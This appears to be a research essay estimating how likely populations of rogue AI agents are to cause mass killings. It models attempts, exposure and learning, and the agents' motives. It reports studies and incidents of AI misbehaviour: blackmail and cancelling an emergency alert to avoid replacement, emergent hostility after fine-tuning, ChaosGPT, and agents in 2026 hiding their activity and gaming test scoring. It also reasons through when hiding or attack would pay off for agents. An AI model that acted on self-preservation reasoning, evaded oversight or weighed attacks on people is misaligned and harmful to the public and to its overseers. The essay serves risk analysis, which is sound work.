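*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) uses almost the same formula to estimate how long a civilisation can survive once many people can end it. In the model, *E* people, groups or states have that ability, and each has a chance *P* of using it in any year. The chance that civilisation lasts *y* years is (1 − *P*)^(*E* × *y*), so civilisation has an even chance of ending within about 0.7 ÷ (*E* × *P*) years.

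To gauge how large *E* might become, Sotos counted about 180,000 people who had written at least five scientific articles on genetic techniques in eight years. If all of them could end civilisation, and each had a one in ten million chance of doing so in any year, civilisation would have an even chance of ending within about 39 years. With 10,000 such people, it would take about 700 years to reach an even chance, though there would be a 1% chance of civilisation ending in the first ten.

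Sotos notes that machines could count towards *E* if they had the necessary technology, so a rogue population might in principle increase *E* greatly. But he has no measurement of *P*. His model also assumes that actors decide independently, that *E* and *P* stay constant, and that launched attacks never fail. The last assumption is the hardest to accept because attackers have often failed with biological and chemical weapons.

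The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a similar argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, without estimating a probability. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from common materials. Almost nobody would want to use one, but among billions of people there would be enough who did to destroy hundreds of cities.

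The number of successful attempts needed for a catastrophe depends on how much harm each one does. Bostrom imagines that five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear device in a year. Most cities would probably survive in a world where that was possible. If the same team could instead spend the year making a disease that killed billions after a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years.

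Bostrom regards it as an open question whether such a technology exists, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it doesn't. His hypothesis applies only while governments have limited ability to stop individuals and to cooperate with one another.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects that Bostrom's urn metaphor makes invention look random, when researchers could map dangerous technologies in advance and avoid them. He also argues that the share of people who would destroy civilisation is not fixed, because oppressive governments and extreme ideologies increase it. He intends both points to add to Bostrom's argument rather than refute it.

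### Obstacles that every copy shares

Nielsen's *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) describes a rough opposite of that hypothesis, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", in which people are extremely unlikely ever to find a technology that makes the end of civilisation nearly inevitable. Nobody knows which hypothesis is true, and making more attempts would not change which one is.

The same uncertainty applies to a rogue agent's attack. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the attack is impossible for every agent in the population, because of an obstacle that none of them can overcome, and a 10% chance that each attempt succeeds 1% of the time. The average chance per attempt is still 0.1%, but the total is very different:

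| Number of attempts | Independent, each with a 0.1% chance | 90% chance that all are impossible, otherwise 1% each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 10% |

In this example, the total probability cannot exceed 10%. A thousand attempts carry only about the same total probability as 105 independent ones, and the next nine thousand add almost nothing.

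Sotos says that if *P* varies around its average, civilisation will end sooner than his model predicts. That is true when actors differ. If 900 of 1,000 attempts have no chance and the other 100 each have a 1% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63.4%, slightly more than if all 1,000 had a 0.1% chance. But when all the actors share one unknown value, as in the table, uncertainty about that value makes at least one success less likely.

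A rogue population is probably closer to the second case, because copies of one model have the same parameters. They tend to lack the same knowledge, make the same wrong assumptions and overlook the same warning signs. Notes that help one generation avoid an error can also spread a false belief to all its successors. METR found the same tendency in repeated tasks, where an agent's attempts at one task usually all succeeded or all failed.

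Some obstacles would be the same for very different agents. If every supplier refuses to sell a material to unknown customers, it makes no difference which model wrote the order or how often the agents try.

A population could reduce this problem by using several models, trying different kinds of attack, or working with different people. Each new open-weight model would also give it another chance. If each of five generations of models had an independent 10% chance of making the attack possible, the chance that at least one did would be about 41%. The real figure would be lower, because a new model doesn't remove obstacles outside the software. Even so, five years of access to new models could matter much more than a thousand extra attempts with an old one.

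A long series of failures would also be evidence that the attack is impossible. In the example, the chance that the attack is possible at all falls from 10% to about 4% after 100 failed attempts, and to less than 0.1% after 500. The absence of known attacks by rogue agents is not evidence of this kind, because there is no public record of any rogue agent having tried.

### Failures that expose the agents

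The basic formula assumes that agents can make all *n* attempts whatever happens in earlier ones. But a failed attack may lead police to the people who helped, the accounts used to pay them and the machines that sent the instructions.

Suppose each failure has a 5% chance of ending the campaign for good. The chance that the campaign ever succeeds is then

*p* ÷ (*p* + 0.05 × (1 − *p*))

At *p* = 0.1%, the chance of at least one success is about 2%, even with no other limit on the number of attempts, because the agents make only about 20 attempts on average before the campaign ends. A thousand independent attempts would give a 63% chance. To match that, failures would have to be so well hidden that only about one in 1,700 ended the campaign.

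But a single investigation might not stop all the agents. If 100 groups of agents ran separate campaigns, and exposing one group did not affect the others, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 86%. Together they would make about 2,000 attempts, and each group would need its own money, helpers and premises. A public warning after the first discovery could also make success harder for all of them.

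Exposure is therefore a much stronger limit on physical attacks than on hacking. An agent that fails at an intrusion may lose one stolen account, which it can replace within an hour. Replacing a laboratory and the people who worked in it would take much longer, and the police might be watching for a second attempt.

### When agents learn from failure

Agents may also improve as they go. Suppose *p* starts at 0.1% and rises by a fixed proportion after each failure, while each failure still has a 5% chance of ending the campaign:

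| Rise in *p* after each failure | Chance that the campaign ever succeeds |
| --- | --- |
| none | 2% |
| 5% (from 0.1% to 0.105%, and so on) | 6% |
| 10% | 15% |
| 50% | 51% |

Learning outweighs exposure if *p* rises fast enough between attempts. The campaign has a 95% chance of surviving each failure, so while *p* is small, it has to rise by more than about 5.3% each time (1 ÷ 0.95 = 1.053) for the next attempt to add more to the total than the last one did. Even then, the campaign may be more likely to end in discovery than in success.

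If *p* rose by 50% after each failure, it would go from 0.1% to about 13% after 12 failures, which would be extremely fast. Agents may improve at about that rate when they can see at once what went wrong, as in Anthropic's installation test, where copies improved by reading earlier copies' notes. Failures in a secret physical project are harder to learn from. If hired helpers stop replying, an agent may not know whether the police arrested them, they lost interest or the materials never arrived.

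Aum Shinrikyo did learn through years of trial and error, but its leaders could inspect their own equipment and question their own staff.

### When defenders learn too

If defenders reduce *p* by just 1% of its current value after each failure, the chance that any attempt ever succeeds is only about 9.5%, even with unlimited attempts and no exposure. Most of that chance comes from the early attempts, because the later ones are very unlikely to succeed.

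White uses presidential assassinations to show that past rates predict rare human acts poorly. Assassins killed three of the ten American presidents who served between 1865 and 1901. Someone extending that rate in 1902 would have expected about five more assassinations in the twentieth century, but there was only one. White doesn't explain why the rate fell, but better protection is probably part of the reason, since the Secret Service began guarding presidents full-time after the 1901 assassination.

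Sotos is less optimistic about defence. A vaccine or filter may stop only one kind of attack, and attackers can then move on to another. If a million different attacks were possible and each took a year to counter, countering them one at a time would take a million years. Defenders would also have to manufacture and distribute each defence, and decide to use it in time. But a defence can be much broader than his example allows. Checking customers, watching for unusual outbreaks and keeping hospitals ready all help against new kinds of attack.

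Whether agents or investigators learn faster probably depends on the stage at which attempts fail. An agent that abandons a plan after a private test learns something without alerting anyone. If it fails while trying to buy from a supplier, or after someone is injured, investigators may learn more than it does. Agents may therefore have the advantage in early planning and lose it once people and materials are involved.

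### What counts as an attempt

In the formula, *p* must be the chance of success for each of the *n* attempts. Suppose agents write a million plans, one plan in a thousand leads to a physical attempt, and each physical attempt has a 0.1% chance of success. That makes 1,000 physical attempts, so the expected number of successes is one and the chance of at least one is 63%. Applying the 0.1% to all million plans would wrongly give 1,000 expected successes.

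A sub-frontier agent can write a plan for a few dollars or less and send messages for almost nothing. An attempt that reaches the physical stage costs far more, because it needs materials, somewhere to work and people willing to take part. Sotos makes the same distinction in his model, counting only actors who can both obtain a weapon and deliver it on a sufficient scale. For nuclear weapons he puts *E* at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia, even though weapon designs are comparatively well known.

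Righetti's estimates for lone attackers and epidemics show how large the difference can be. He estimates that about 89,000 people could currently engineer a suitable virus, but his central estimates imply only about one release every 130 years. That is a yearly chance of roughly one in 12 million for each capable person, close to the one in ten million used above to illustrate Sotos's model. He also expects obstacles such as the police to stop about two thirds of attempts by biologists with doctorates and a third of attempts by others.

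Money may limit how many attempts a rogue population can make long before the number of agents does. Suppose the population has $5 million a year left after paying for its computers, and one serious physical attempt costs $250,000. It can afford 20 attempts a year, or 100 in five years. If each attempt has a *p* = 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 9.5%, assuming the attempts are independent and nothing ends the campaign early. If each failure also carries a 5% chance of exposure that ends the campaign, the chance falls to just under 2%. Ten million agents instead of ten thousand would change neither figure unless the extra agents earned more money or found more helpers.

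Attacks on computers are different because every stage can require few resources, so *n* could reach many thousands. Successes would also be more frequent, but most would do little harm. Adding up the deaths is then more useful than the formula for at least one success. For example, 350 hospital attacks that each caused three deaths would pass the threshold of 1,000. The formula still applies to a rare attack on a power or water system that could kill thousands at once, but the number of useful attempts may be small because a weak agent may fail at the same step every time.

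The thousand physical attempts with unconventional weapons in the opening example would be unprecedented. The University of Maryland's database contains only 284 such attacks and attempts by non-state groups in 35 years, so a population of rogue agents would have to make three and a half times as many by itself. Cheap automated laboratories or a large supply of willing helpers could make that possible, but extra copies of the software would not be enough.

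## Whether rogue agents would have a motive to kill many people

Rogue agents will try to kill many people only if some of them have a reason to, however many attempts they could make. An agent has a motive to kill if killing would help it reach its goal, whether or not it feels hatred or anything else. It may also kill without a motive, by pursuing another goal without regard for the people it harms.

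### Dependence on people

The simplest argument against a motive is that rogue agents depend on human society. People provide the electricity, network connections and replacement parts that the agents' computers need. The agents' income also comes from people, whether they earn it, beg for it or steal it. Agents that destroyed human society would last only until the power stations stopped or their machines wore out, because robots can't yet do the maintenance.

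A mass killing would also provoke a far more determined hunt for rogue agents than fraud does. Governments and internet companies would probably delete every one they found, including those not involved in the attack.

Agents that want to persist have a strong reason not to cause human extinction or the collapse of society, because they depend on people to maintain their power supply. But they could keep that supply through a catastrophe that killed a million people. The World Health Organization estimates that the COVID-19 pandemic caused about 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, and the electricity grid and the internet kept running in most of the world. At the scale of a million deaths, the main deterrent is that people would hunt the agents down afterward.

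The argument also assumes that agents can foresee the consequences of their actions. Luna, an agent that ran a shop in San Francisco, failed to schedule staff for the shop's opening day. A weak agent could easily misjudge how many people an action would kill or how a government would respond.

### Parasites that kill their hosts

Many biologists once expected parasites to evolve towards harmlessness, since a parasite that kills its host loses its home. In *Coevolution of hosts and parasites* (1982), Roy Anderson and Robert May showed that this need not happen. They started from the number of new infections that each infected host causes in a population of *N* hosts:

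*R*₀ = *βN* ÷ (*μ* + *α* + *v*)

Here *β* is the rate at which the parasite spreads between hosts, *μ* is the hosts' ordinary death rate, *α* is the extra death rate the parasite causes (its virulence), and *v* is the hosts' recovery rate. If virulence brought the parasite no benefit, *R*₀ would be highest when *α* was zero. But a parasite that multiplies faster inside its host may both spread more easily and do more damage, in which case *β* rises with *α*. Selection can then favour intermediate virulence. For example, if *β* rises with the square root of *α*, *R*₀ is highest when *α* equals *μ* + *v*.

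Anderson and May applied this idea to the myxoma virus, which Australian scientists released in 1950 to control rabbits. The original strain killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected. Within a few years, less deadly strains had spread, but the most common ones still killed well over half of the rabbits they infected. Biologists have since found good evidence of this trade-off in some diseases and little in others.

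The comparison works fairly well for an agent and the computer it runs on. An agent that uses so much of a computer's power that the owner notices will lose the computer, so selection should favour agents that use a moderate amount.

This argument works much less well for killing people. A parasite lives in the animal it kills, whereas a rogue agent runs on a server that may be thousands of miles from its victims. The main threat to the agents is that people will hunt them down, and because that affects the whole population of agents, the lineage responsible for the killing may do little worse than the rest. Selection also needs many rounds to act. The deadliest strain of myxoma became less common over millions of separate infections, but a single catastrophe might happen before selection had removed the agents capable of causing it.

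### Removing a threat

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro argued that a sufficiently advanced AI system would try to protect itself and acquire resources whatever its final goal, unless its designers prevented it. Even a robot built only to play chess would resist being turned off, because it can't win games while it is off. Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He called such aims instrumental, meaning that they help achieve many different final goals.

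People are the main threat to a rogue agent's survival, so self-preservation could give it a reason to harm them. But killing is usually a bad way for a weak agent to protect itself. Moving to another server is easier and attracts less attention, while killing a thousand people would leave alive nearly everyone who could delete the agent. Omohundro and Bostrom's argument also concerned systems much more capable than the agents considered here.

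Experiments provide some evidence that models will let a person die to avoid replacement. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic put 16 models in charge of a fictional company's email. When Claude Opus 4 learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair, it blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs. In a more extreme scenario, the executive was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and most of the models canceled the emergency alert in at least some runs.

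The researchers described this scenario as extremely contrived, and they had seen no such behaviour in real use. The victim was the one person in the model's way. The experiment is evidence that models can treat a death as acceptable, but it is little evidence of whether they would have a reason to kill people at random.

### Salib and Goldstein's game

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue more formally in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that humans and AIs could have reason to attack each other even if both would prefer peace. The argument concerns AIs that have goals conflicting with ours, can anticipate what people will do, and have "moderate power", meaning roughly human-level abilities.

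In their game, each side can either attack or ignore the other. A human attack includes shutting AIs down or retraining them, and an AI attack is anything that could stop humans from pursuing their own goals. The payoffs measure how well each side achieves its aims:

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIs attack | AIs 1,000, humans 1,000 | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs ignore | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | AIs 3,000, humans 3,000 |

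If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore them, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. The AIs do better by attacking in both cases, and so do humans. Mutual attack is therefore the only equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which neither side could do better by changing its choice alone. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because mutual attack leaves each side with 1,000 when both could have had 3,000 by ignoring each other.

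Only the order of the numbers matters. That order reflects the assumptions that a successful attacker gains the other side's resources, that fighting destroys some of what both sides want, and that attacking is better than being attacked. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might describe the situation better.

They do not think that threatening AIs with punishment would help, because an AI that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose. A legal right not to be deleted might help, but only under some assumptions. With the payoffs above, it could make obeying humans worth 1,500 to the AIs, more than they would get from a fight. If the payoff for a one-sided attack were 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such arrangement could satisfy both sides.

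Salib and Goldstein's preferred solution is to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue. Humans and AIs could then gain from trade year after year, and a war would end those gains. Mutual attack would still be an equilibrium, but peace would be one too, and each side would want to do whatever it expected the other to do. A population of rogue agents would fit this arrangement poorly, because the proposal would not give AIs a right to copy themselves.

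The game isn't meant for AIs that people can reliably control, which Salib and Goldstein call "low-power." They give GPT-4 as an example, since its owner can turn it off instantly. A rogue population of weak agents doesn't quite fit their categories, because nobody can reliably turn it off but it has almost no chance of defeating humanity.

That changes the payoffs a great deal. Suppose an attack on people who were ignoring the agents succeeded with probability *q* and otherwise left the agents with nothing. It would be worth 5,000 × *q*, which is more than the 3,000 from peace only if *q* is above 60%. Rogue agents would not have the option of peace, because people would already be deleting them. But they could hide, which isn't an option in the game. If hiding was worth 300 to them, it would be better than an attack with a 1% chance of winning 5,000, which is worth 50.

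For agents too weak to win, Salib and Goldstein's game is also a better argument for hiding than for mass killing. They argue that either side would try to disable the other permanently, because anything less invites retaliation. An AI that killed only one chief executive, for example, would face reprisals from a much larger group of people. An attack that killed a thousand people, or even a million, would also leave survivors who could retaliate.

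Agents that expected better open-weight models would have another reason to wait. This would restrain them only while they were weak, so people would have a reason to remove them early.

### Threats that go wrong

An agent might threaten to kill people without wanting to do it, in order to extort money or deter governments from deleting it. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear deterrence, explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how such threats can work even when carrying them out would hurt the side making them. That side can create a risk of disaster that it doesn't fully control, so the other side has to take the threat seriously.

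The threat works only if the risk is real, so a mistake by either side could lead the agent to carry it out. A government might think the threat was a bluff. An agent that lost contact with its copies during an ordinary network failure might wrongly conclude that somebody had deleted them. Weak agents often misread situations, so they would be more likely to make this kind of mistake.

A rogue agent would find it hard to make a believable threat of mass death. It would have to reveal itself and prove that it had a weapon, since hoaxers could make the same claim without one. If the agents had no leader, none of them could guarantee that the others would stop once a government gave in. Smaller threats are much more practical for extortion, as ransomware gangs already show.

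### Harm that nobody intended

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that knocks over a vase because it has been rewarded only for moving a box across the room. Rogue agents trying to earn money could similarly kill people without having a motive to kill them. For example, a long campaign of ransomware attacks on hospitals could cause mass casualties even if every agent involved wanted only the ransom.

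Seeking money is probably the most plausible reason for a population of weak rogue agents to cause deaths, because it requires no unusual goal. It is much less plausible as a cause of a million deaths, since agents seeking money have little reason to do that much damage and a strong reason to avoid being hunted for it.

Competition could make agents more careless about people. Hendrycks, who argued in 2023 that natural selection favours selfish AI systems, expects agents that ignore moral limits to have an advantage over those that respect them. Rogue agents willing to rob a hospital, for example, would have more ways to earn money than those that refused. This trait could spread without anyone choosing it. One commercial platform, build or die, already selects agents by income. The company says on its promotional page, *Autonomous AI Agents*, that its agents must pay for themselves from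 a deposit and that those that waste computing "die". This selects for earning money, and whether it also selects for harm depends on which activities are profitable and which the platform forbids.

Retraining can also change a model's behaviour in unintended ways. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. On a selected set of unrelated questions, the model then gave hostile or harmful answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. The effect was weaker in an open-weight model from the Qwen family. Rogue agents that retrained a model to hack better might therefore also make it more hostile to people, although giving a hostile answer is very different from pursuing a hostile plan for months.

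### People who supply the aim

A person could also give an agent a destructive goal and release it, in which case none of these arguments is needed. An anonymous user tried something like this in April 2023, within weeks of the release of Auto-GPT, a free program that let OpenAI's models work through a task in many steps. The user called their version ChaosGPT and gave it goals that included destroying humanity and achieving immortality. It searched the web for the most destructive weapons, posted about one of them on Twitter and tried to enlist another AI agent, which refused. Twitter later suspended the account.

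ChaosGPT was harmless, may have been a joke, and was not a rogue agent, since its user could stop it. It is still good evidence that at least one person will give an agent such a goal as soon as the software is available. Today's open-weight models are far more capable than the ones ChaosGPT used, so a similar agent could be more dangerous even if its creator meant it as a joke.

An agent with this kind of goal might not care whether people hunted it down afterwards. It would depend on society for power and money while it prepared, but this would restrain it only until it was ready to attack.

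### What agents wanted in the incidents of 2026

In the best-documented incidents of 2026, the agents seem to have been trying to complete their tasks. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were mainly looking for clues about how their test was scored, and nothing in the published findings suggests that they wanted to hurt anyone.

Two other cases look similar. Reuters reported, according to the Swedish business site Dagens PS, that researchers had traced more than 15,000 edits on a German programming wiki to OpenAI's agents. The agents reportedly used the wiki as a noticeboard and discussed how to avoid detection. OpenAI said it could not comment meaningfully on a report it had not seen. In the other case, agents running on Tencent's cloud service tried more than 2,600 times to collect data from a rival's online maps. When volunteers investigating the agents planted a tip about a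 free AI service, the agents sent messages to that service. Tencent's AI division confirmed in October that the activity came from an evaluation of an outside model, during which the agents had browsed the web in ways the division had not planned.

These agents broke rules, hid what they were doing and looked for resources, but they did so to complete ordinary tasks. That makes harm as a side effect look more likely than deliberate killing. Their behavior is weaker evidence about a rogue population, whose agents might have no assigned task and would have to keep themselves running for years.

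### Agents that must pay their own way

The agents on iLands, a platform that opened in July 2026, are in a situation somewhat closer to that of rogue agents. Each has a name, a memory and a balance of tokens, which are credits it spends whenever it reasons, sends a message or uses a tool. iLands said at its launch that an agent goes dormant when its balance runs out but keeps its history and possessions. According to Mint's *AI bots are flooding researchers with requests for data, money and collaboration* (2026), the platform showed more than 81,000 active agents on 25 September.

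When they needed money, many of these agents emailed strangers. *The Worst Spam Emails* (Tedium, 2026) reports that its writer received more than a dozen offers in three days to do his research for about $25. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) lists other services that agents offered Koebler's news site, such as checking an article for $20 or describing what was happening on surveillance cameras. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher who studies AI consciousness, told Koebler that he had received about 40 emails in a week, most of which asked for money in some way.

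Some agents appealed to pity. In *AI Has Learned to Panhandle*, Tangermann (2026) quotes one called Yun, which had received no orders in 26 days and described looking for work as "a survival mechanic for me". Its profile picture appeared to show a child.

Begging occasionally worked. After a philosopher posted an email from an agent called Pip, one person paid it $20 for a job and another paid it $50 to describe what being an AI agent was like, according to the Greek news site Newmoney. Another agent, Wren, asked a local newspaper to pay $75 for an article. By 29 September, Wren had earned nothing and had enough credit for five more days, Dagens PS reports.

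Kaixin Tang, the founder of iLands, told Sebo that a review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration" behind the emails. If so, the agents came up with the idea of begging on their own, though the platform's rules gave them a reason to look for money.

None of these reports mentions an agent threatening anyone. This is mildly reassuring, but most of the agents were under little pressure. Inc. Russia reports that users still bought about 80% of the tokens. It also reports that the agents ran on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, among others. According to Dagens PS, only 173 agents, about 0.2% of the total, had gone dormant for lack of money in September. The company could also remove any agent that misbehaved, although one of its founders admitted that it could not guarantee it would stop malicious conduct, especially if a user encouraged the agent.

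Schneier's *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* describes a similar case outside iLands. It reproduces a message from an agent that said it had 24 hours to increase the $4.75 in its digital wallet to $10. The agent's instructions forbade it to forge documents or use its operator's identity. These limits matter because a rogue agent might keep a goal like this one after losing them.

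### A few harmful lineages

Most rogue agents may well have no reason to kill anyone, but the average agent's motives matter less than how much the agents differ. Suppose each agent has a score for how inclined it is to attempt a mass killing, and only those that score 5 or more will try. If the scores follow a normal curve, two populations of 100,000 agents might look like this:

| | Average score | Standard deviation | Agents expected to score 5 or more |
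| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Similar agents | 0 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Varied agents | −1 | 2 | 135 |

The varied population is more peaceful on average, but it contains 135 agents that would try, while the other probably contains none. Nobody has measured such scores, and real ones might not follow a normal curve. The example shows only that observing a few hundred peaceful agents would reveal little about the most dangerous ones.

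Copies of one model with the same instructions should differ little. A population becomes more varied as its agents switch to different models, retrain them, rewrite their own instructions or accumulate different notes. People can also add agents with different aims. This variety is also a problem for Salib and Goldstein's game, which treats all AIs as one player. They defend this simplification on the grounds that copies with identical goals could coordinate. In a varied population, however, one lineage might attack even though the rest would suffer for it.

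The harmful agents would also need money. If a population has $5 million a year to spare and the 135 agents have a proportionate share, they have $6,750 a year between them. If one serious physical attempt costs $250,000, they would need to save for 37 years. They could afford an attempt much sooner if a wealthy person supported them, if they were unusually good at fraud, or if they chose an attack on computers, which costs far less.

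Other rogue agents could make an attack easier or harder. They might unknowingly help by sharing tools, notes and stolen passwords with any agent that asked. But they would also have a reason to expose a lineage that was planning an attack, since the attack would prompt a hunt for all of them. According to Mint, agents on iLands can report one another's bad behaviour to the company. Rogue agents, however, would have to recognise what the others were planning and then contact the authorities that were trying to delete them.
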